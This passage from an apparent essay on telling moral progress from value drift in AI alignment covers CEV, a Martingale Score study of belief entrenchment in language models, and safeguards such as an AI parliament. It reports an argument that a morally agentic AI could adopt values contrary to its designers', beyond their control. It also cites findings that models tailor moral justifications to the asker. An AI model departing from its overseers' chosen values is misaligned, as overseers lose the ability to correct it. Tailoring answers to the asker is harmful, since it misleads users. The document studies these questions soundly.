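These small, invented examples prove only that each goal can fail. Carroll and colleagues think their model could easily be extended to a society's changing values, but they leave that to future work.

### What people would want if they knew more

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the best-known proposal for choosing one set of preferences as the correct one. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts.

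CEV extends this to humanity. An AI system would estimate what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It would act where those wishes agreed. For example, suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If Fred would reject his plan once he hated Steve less, the plan isn't part of his volition.

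CEV has an important advantage over a forecast because it doesn't assume that later values are better. A slaveholder in 1700 who relied on false beliefs about Africans might have rejected slavery if he had known the truth, even though attitudes around him were moving the other way. Better-informed people could also think of new moral concepts. CEV avoids the lag model's runaway effect too, because it doesn't use the speed at which opinion is changing. But it still starts from real people, whose values AI may already have influenced.

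Yudkowsky uses three measures to decide how far to trust an extrapolation:

- Spread is how unpredictable the person's volition is.
- Muddle is how much it contradicts itself.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as she is now.

When these are high, the AI should be slower to act on a positive wish than on a warning. Suppose there were an 80% probability that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky might have the AI stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but he would not have it urge everyone to eat more. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, he would want the attempt to fail visibly and safely. ProgressGym's quadratic method does nearly the opposite, since it produces its strongest forecasts when a society's answers swing back and forth.

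The main difficulty is that nobody has a reliable procedure for finding out what people would want under these conditions. Yudkowsky recognises that calling a procedure an extrapolation of someone's volition doesn't make it one. Researchers also can't check the result against later opinion, as they could with a forecast. Carroll and colleagues classify CEV as a goal that requires a normative choice, and a developer would make that choice by deciding what counts as being better informed or a better person.

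Another objection is that humanity may have no shared volition to discover. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that people have the detailed, particular morality of their own culture instead of a hidden common goal. It discusses a story in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist accept each other's arguments and agree not to impose their moralities on one another. According to the paper, AI alignment research often assumes such agreement without stating it.

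Yudkowsky can reply that CEV doesn't assume agreement on everything, and that the AI should leave options open where people's wishes diverge. He also doesn't measure agreement by simple majority, because a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might offset a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Leaving options open makes CEV safer but less useful as a source of moral progress, since it might give no guidance on the most controversial questions.

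*Position* (2026) proposes some standards that don't depend on people's preferences. AI systems would aim to be competent and would adapt to different values, but only within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Accuracy and honesty would have undermined many defences of slavery, but lawfulness can preserve injustice. The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required citizens to help return people who had escaped from slavery, so a law-abiding chatbot could not have helped to hide them. It could still have argued for repealing the Act, which suggests that a fixed rule about an AI's conduct is less dangerous than a fixed rule about which views it may defend.

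### Could AI reason about ethics instead?

An AI system that reasoned well about ethics could propose a new moral concept and give reasons for it, which people could then examine. Qiu and colleagues suggest this as a way around the limits of historical data. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites some encouraging research, in which people judged language models' moral advice to be at least as good as that of professional ethicists, but it also cites evidence that models apply abstract principles inconsistently and adapt their justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

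What we can expect from such reasoning depends partly on whether there are moral facts to discover. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, an AI that was a genuine moral agent could discover and adopt them regardless of what its designers wanted. Its values would then differ from the ones its designers chose wherever the designers were wrong. This would be the most complete protection against locking in present mistakes, but it would require giving up control over the AI's values. If there are no moral facts, an AI could reason perfectly from its starting values and still reach conclusions that don't bind people who started with different ones.

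*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) argues that building artificial moral agents is unrealistic, because researchers have no agreed account of consciousness and still dispute whether current systems are agents. But an AI doesn't have to be a moral agent to help people reason, because people can assess its argument about animal suffering, for example, without knowing whether it is conscious.

The more immediate problem is telling good moral reasoning from a convincing imitation. Ethics has no test comparable to checking a mathematical proof step by step. Kasat and colleagues suspect that current models produce such imitations, which they call "moral ventriloquism". Kirgis found that different companies' models have different moral leanings. If two AI reasoners reached opposite conclusions, those leanings might explain the disagreement better than the strength of their arguments.

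AI's persuasive power makes this harder. People change their minds after talking with AI systems even when the AI's claims are inaccurate, so the fact that an AI convinced them is poor evidence that it is right. Even if the AI only asked Socratic questions, as Qiu suggests, its choice of questions could steer the user. Questions about animal pain would probably lead to different conclusions about meat than questions about farmers' livelihoods.

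Even if the historical record can't provide a target for AI, it could help test whether AI reasoning can go beyond the values in its training data. Researchers could train a capable model only on text written before 1700, give it the arguments and evidence available at the time, and ask it to reason about slavery. If the model came to reject slavery even though most of its sources accepted it, and gave reasons that survived scrutiny, that would be evidence that AI can do this. Existing models trained only on historical text are too weak for a fair test, and modern models' training data includes how the debate ended.

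## How can moral progress be told apart from drift?

No single test separates moral progress from moral drift. Progress depends on whether a change made things better, and drift depends on why people changed their views, so a change can be both or neither. The most practical test is whether people would keep their new view after learning what caused it. Passing this test doesn't show that the view is right, but a society can take some precautions without knowing which direction is right.

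Two cases show how the proposed tests differ. The first is the abolition of slavery, which nearly everyone counts as progress. The second is a hypothetical change in opinion about AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or partners. At first, most people in a country regard a companion as a poor substitute for a person. Ten years later, most of them think a relationship with a companion is as good as one with a human being, and that deleting a companion wrongs the companion itself. In the meantime, nearly everyone has discussed the subject with chatbots whose answers favored these later views.

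### Does the change widen moral concern?

Singer's expanding circle, mentioned earlier, gives the simplest test. Sauer and colleagues call him the most influential defender of a single criterion for moral progress. Abolition passes the test, but so does the change in attitudes to AI companions, and it would seem to pass even if companions felt nothing. Singer would answer that only beings with interests belong in the circle. We then need to know whether companions have interests, and what they say is poor evidence because developers can train them to sound affectionate.

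The test also misses some kinds of progress. Sauer and colleagues mention "demoralization", in which people stop condemning something harmless, such as lending money at interest. This removes a pointless rule without bringing anyone new into the moral circle. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer treats wider concern as one of many types of progress, and often as a by-product of other gains.

Buchanan and Powell list ten types of moral progress in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*. They count some expansions of the moral circle as improvements in moral reasoning because they remove an arbitrary restriction. Abolition qualifies because race was never a good reason to deny anyone freedom. People who exclude AI companions do so on the grounds that companions can't be harmed, which would be a good reason if it were true.

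Motives can make it harder to classify a change as progress or drift. In 212, the Roman emperor Caracalla extended citizenship to all free adult men in Roman territory, perhaps to raise taxes, recruit soldiers or calm unrest. If those were his motives, Buchanan and Powell would call the edict moral progress only in a weaker sense, because it didn't come from anyone's moral capacities. A company might campaign against deleting AI companions because customers who keep them go on paying. If companions have interests, the campaign's success could be both progress and drift.

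Other philosophers use several criteria at once. Martha Nussbaum lists ten capabilities that every government should secure, including bodily health, practical reason, play and affiliation with others. Abolition improves nearly all of them. Companions might improve play, but whether they improve affiliation depends on whether a relationship with one counts as affiliation, the very question in dispute. After ten years of slanted answers, most people in the invented country would say it does. Substantive tests like these are therefore weakest when the values of the people applying them may have drifted.

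### Does it matter how the change came about?

Procedural tests try to avoid this problem by judging how a society changed its mind. In his book *Moral Progress*, Philip Kitcher treats progress as movement away from a problem rather than towards a goal. Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* summarises his method as a conversation that includes the perspectives of everyone affected. The conversation is emotional as well as intellectual, and Kitcher intends it for real people rather than ideal ones.

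The legislatures that ended slavery in Britain's colonies and the United States had no enslaved members, and the American decision came during a civil war. Abolition therefore counts as progress by this test only if we ask what an inclusive conversation would have concluded. The answer is easy here because enslaved people would have taken part.

It is much harder to decide who should have a say about AI companions. Users, their families and people who have lost friends to companions should all be included, but it is unclear whether the companions themselves should be. Leaving them out repeats an old injustice if they can be harmed, but including them gives their developer millions of extra voices if they can't. And if the human participants have all consulted similar chatbots, their views may be less varied than they seem.

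In *Trust the Process*, Sauer (2025) argues that no procedure can define progress. He criticizes the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, who describes progress as a learning process that solves problems. He replies that the Nazi officials at the Wannsee Conference, who planned the murder of Europe's Jews, were also applying experience to what they saw as a problem. He adds that legal recognition of gay marriage made things better without improving anyone's ability to solve problems. The Wannsee example doesn't count against Kitcher's version, which requires the victims' participation. The marriage example is debatable, since many people changed their minds after getting to know gay couples.

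Sauer prefers what he calls a Millian test, after John Stuart Mill, in which the better option is the one preferred by people who have tried both. He knows of no society that gave up slavery and later wanted it back, but France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and Napoleon restored it in 1802. Abolition still passes the test if we ask the people who had lived both as slaves and as free citizens. Many of them in Guadeloupe and Saint-Domingue fought French troops rather than risk being enslaved again. This fits another of Sauer's arguments, that the people who approved of slavery were mostly a small elite.

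The Millian test might give a clear but unreliable answer about AI companions. People who have had both human friends and AI companions might prefer the companions, but using a companion may have changed what they want from a friend. Sauer's own comparison is with someone who has tried crystal meth and warns others against it, but many people who have tried it want more. Children who grow up with AI companions may never know human friendship well enough to compare the two.

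*Moral Teleology* also suggests asking whether the change has improved a society's institutions. Sauer argues that moral gains happen more in institutions than in individual minds, and that institutions preserve these gains for later generations to build on. He believes that social change is biased towards improvement, though improvement isn't guaranteed. The abolition of slavery fits this account because constitutions and treaties now protect it. But institutions can also preserve mistakes, as colonial slave codes did. On this account, a law against deleting AI companions would be progress only if it solved a real problem, and people would need a way to find out if it didn't.

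### Would the view survive learning what caused it?

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, use an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. (One species of baobab does grow wild in north-western Australia, so in this case the belief would be true and still unjustified.)

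Evolutionary debunking arguments claim that natural selection shaped our values, and that it favours values that help us survive and reproduce, whether or not they are correct. Some philosophers use these arguments against particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the preference for our own species, while others use them against morality as a whole.

A chatbot can also take the place of the pill. We then ask whether its influence would have produced the same view even if the view were wrong. If so, we ask how much support the view has without that influence.

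Suppose the chatbots in the invented country favoured companions because raters preferred warm answers, or because the developer sold companions. The chatbots would then have favoured them whether or not companions could be harmed. People who learn this should stop counting the chatbots' agreement as support for their view and consider the other support for it, such as research on AI consciousness or evidence that companions relieve loneliness. If there is little other support and they would drop the view, the change in their view was drift.

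The case for counting abolition as moral progress is much stronger. Some historians think economic interests helped the British and American movements. Buchanan and Powell accept that self-interest may have contributed, but note that abolitionists also made moral appeals against powerful opposition. Learning that some politicians had selfish motives is no reason to think better of slavery, because the evidence of what enslaved people suffered doesn't depend on those motives.

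The test is only whether people would keep the view, and we can investigate that without knowing whether moral reasoning caused the change. If the test required proof that it had, even abolition might fail. Rehren and Blunden (2024) argue that we have no idea whether moral reasoning causes moral progress.

Debunking arguments can also undermine too much. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that the recent worldwide shift towards liberal values is best explained by people discovering moral truths. According to Sauer and colleagues, his critics reply that liberal values spread because they offer safety and protection, and because liberal societies tend to cooperate better and become richer. If that explanation debunks liberal values, it also debunks opposition to slavery. An argument that undermines every moral view equally can't help us tell progress from drift. Dale and Saad consider such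 global arguments the least plausible, partly because it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to overhaul so many beliefs.

People's earlier dismissal of AI companions may also have a suspect cause. Dale and Saad consider whether people are biased against digital minds because of the kinds of cooperation available to our ancestors. Such a bias would not be evidence about whether digital minds matter. If evolution explains the old dismissal and slanted chatbots explain the new devotion, neither attitude deserves much trust, and going back to the old one would be no safer than keeping the new one.

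Researchers could try this test on living people. Among those who had changed their minds, they could tell a random half how the chatbots acquired their lean, show that half the best opposing arguments, and compare the two halves a few months later. If many people in the informed half dropped the view, that would be good evidence of drift. If they kept it, the result would be harder to interpret, because someone who loves her chatbot companion may dismiss any criticism of it.

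AI systems could apply debunking arguments to their own values, since they can learn how people shaped them. Dale and Saad want such systems to err on the side of changing their values too little, because a bad response to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while a good response wouldn't make a dangerous AI safe. For example, an AI that correctly learned to reject prejudice against other species might go on to reject people's special concern for their friends and families.

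### Can you predict your own next opinion?

A statistical test looks for changes of mind that are too predictable. Suppose a woman is 60% confident that deleting a companion harms it, and she is about to read a new study. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the study will raise her confidence to 80%, and a 40% chance that it will lower it to 30%. On average, she expects to end up at:

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%

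This is exactly where she started, as it should be. If she expected to end up at 70% on average, she would already have grounds to be 70% confident and should change her mind now. Statisticians call this the martingale property. If b is a person's present belief, expressed as a probability, and Δb is the next change in it, then for every value of p:

E[Δb | b = p] = 0

In words, the average expected change is zero, whatever the present belief is.

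Qiu and several co-authors used this property to test language models. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, gave six models three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, disputed opinions from r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. The models either reasoned step by step or debated copies of themselves. A separate model read the reasoning and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly each step supported a given answer. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the results:

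Δb = M × b + constant

The slope, M, is the Martingale Score. If M is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to beliefs that start low, a pattern the researchers call belief entrenchment. The last column of the table shows what the average scores would mean for two beliefs that start at 0.1 and 0.9.

| Kind of question | Average score, reasoning step by step | Extra distance between the two beliefs after one step |
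|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.037 | 0.03 |
| Paper decisions | 0.086 | 0.07 |
| Disputed opinions | 0.103 | 0.08 |

With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and type of question. Every model was more entrenched on disputed opinions than on forecasts, whatever its instructions. Debate reduced entrenchment, but telling the models to consider that they might be wrong barely lowered the average score, from 0.075 with no instruction to 0.072.

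Greater entrenchment was also associated with less accurate forecasts. At an entrenchment score of around 0.04, the forecasts were less accurate than answering "50%" every time. The researchers found no such link for paper decisions, and they attribute this to the decisions being unreliable.

The model that read the reasoning may have contributed to these results. If it grew more confident as it read more of an argument for the same conclusion, the score would be positive even if the tested model never changed its position. He and colleagues found that other models and two people gave similar ratings, but they could all share that habit. The tested models, which newer ones have since replaced, also received no new evidence as they reasoned, so the study doesn't show how they would respond to a good objection.

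The score can miss drift entirely. Suppose everyone in the invented country becomes five percentage points more confident each year that companions matter morally. This change is completely predictable, but M is zero because the size of the change doesn't depend on where a person started. The change appears in the constant instead. Anyone looking for drift should therefore check the constant too, over several periods, because a single striking discovery could reasonably move everyone in the same direction once.

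The earlier experiment with a deontological and a utilitarian chatbot shows how such a check could work. Anyone who knew which chatbot a participant would get could predict which way her views would probably move. If she had known this too, she should have given the chatbot's arguments less weight. We can't run this check on abolition, because nobody recorded how confident people were from year to year.

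### What does a predictable moral trend tell us?

A predictable trend in public opinion is not proof of drift, because such a trend can occur even if everybody reasons well. Suppose that half of a country's adults are old, and 30% of them approve of AI companions as partners. The other half are young, and 70% of them approve, so overall approval is 50%. If nobody changes their mind and each new generation resembles the young, approval will eventually reach 70%.

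For an individual, a reliable forecast of opinion presents a choice. Suppose a man is 40% confident that companions matter morally, and he learns that nearly everyone will believe it in thirty years. If people will come to believe it because of good evidence, he should be, say, 90% confident. If slanted chatbots will persuade them, the forecast tells him nothing and he should stay at 40%. If he thinks the two explanations are equally likely, his confidence today should be:

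0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%

Someone who predicts how moral views will change over the next thirty years should adjust his own views now, but only as far as he trusts the causes of the change. Someone in 1780 who expected better arguments and testimony to bring about abolition should have opposed slavery at once. Someone in 1600 who expected profit to drive the growth of plantation slavery should have given that forecast no moral weight.

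An AI system that learns from moral trends faces the same problem. If it can identify good reasons behind a predicted change, it should act on those reasons now, and the forecast adds little. If it can't, it needs some other basis for trusting the trend.

This reasoning treats moral views as beliefs that can be true or false. Someone who rejects moral realism can apply it to a different question, such as "What would I think if I had heard all the arguments?"

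### Precautions that don't require knowing the answer

A society may have to make laws about companions before any of these tests gives a clear result. Several measures could keep its values open to correction, but some reduce the risk of lock-in while increasing the risk of drift, or the reverse.

| Measure | Effect on lock-in | Effect on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve a variety of views | Lowers the risk | Lowers the risk for society as a whole, though isolated groups may drift further |
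| Require agreement among varied AI systems | Raises the risk | Lowers the risk |
| Keep changes reversible | Lowers the risk | Makes drift easier to undo, but also leaves good reforms exposed to it |
| Limit the speed of change | Raises the risk | Lowers the risk of sudden drift, but not of slow drift |
| Build a morally exploratory society | Lowers the risk | Could lower or raise the risk, depending on why some values win |

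Variety helps because dissenters can point out mistakes, and chatbots with different leanings are less likely to push everyone in the same direction. It also makes the Millian test possible, since the comparison requires some people to keep living without AI companions. This is a reason to protect a variety of opinions, but not every practice. It would not justify keeping slavery in a few states for comparison, for example.

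Dale and Saad apply the same idea to AI systems. They propose a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only if most or all members agreed. A misleading argument might persuade one member but would be less likely to persuade them all. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three members independently has a 10% chance of accepting a harmful proposal and a 70% chance of accepting a good reform.

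| Rule | Harmful proposal passes | Good reform passes |
|---|---|---|
| One AI decides | 10% | 70% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 78.4% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 34.3% |

A majority rule improves both results, while unanimity protects better against harm but blocks most good reforms. These figures hold only if the members make mistakes independently. In Dale and Saad's simplest illustration, all three members are versions of GPT-4 with different training, so the same argument might fool all of them. Dale and Saad accept that the parliament will tend towards inaction, because they expect that people can correct a failure to act. That is reasonable if the present situation is tolerable, but in a slave society, a single member who defended slavery could block abolition under the unanimity rule.

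Some decisions are easier to reverse than others. A country unsure whether AI companions matter morally could require companies to archive an unwanted companion's data instead of deleting it. If people later decided that companions did matter, they could restore the companion, and if not, they would have paid only for storage. Giving companions legal rights would be harder to undo, because millions of people might by then depend on those rights. A law may also last because nobody remembers life without it, even if it is easy to repeal.

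A speed limit could require two votes a year apart. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, most of the AI's effect faded within ten months, so a year's delay might undo much of the effect of a brief campaign. The delay would do little against chatbots that kept favoring the same side all year. Delay also harms the people a reform would help. When Britain ended slavery in most of its colonies in 1834, it made most of the roughly 800,000 people it freed continue working as largely unpaid "apprentices", and the system lasted until 1838.

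The morally exploratory society that MacAskill imagines in *What We Owe the Future* combines several of these measures. Different communities try different ways of living, and better values tend to prevail over time. Free speech lets people argue about the results, and fairly free migration lets them leave places that treat them badly. People's choices about where to live would have counted heavily against slavery, since enslaved people risked their lives to escape and free people didn't choose to be enslaved.

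Migration would be weaker evidence about AI companions. If people moved to countries where companions were common, life there might be better, or the companions might just be very good at keeping people attached to them. Comparing countries would also be uninformative if the same few AI models advised people in all of them. The comparison would be more useful if some communities used models with different leanings, or none.
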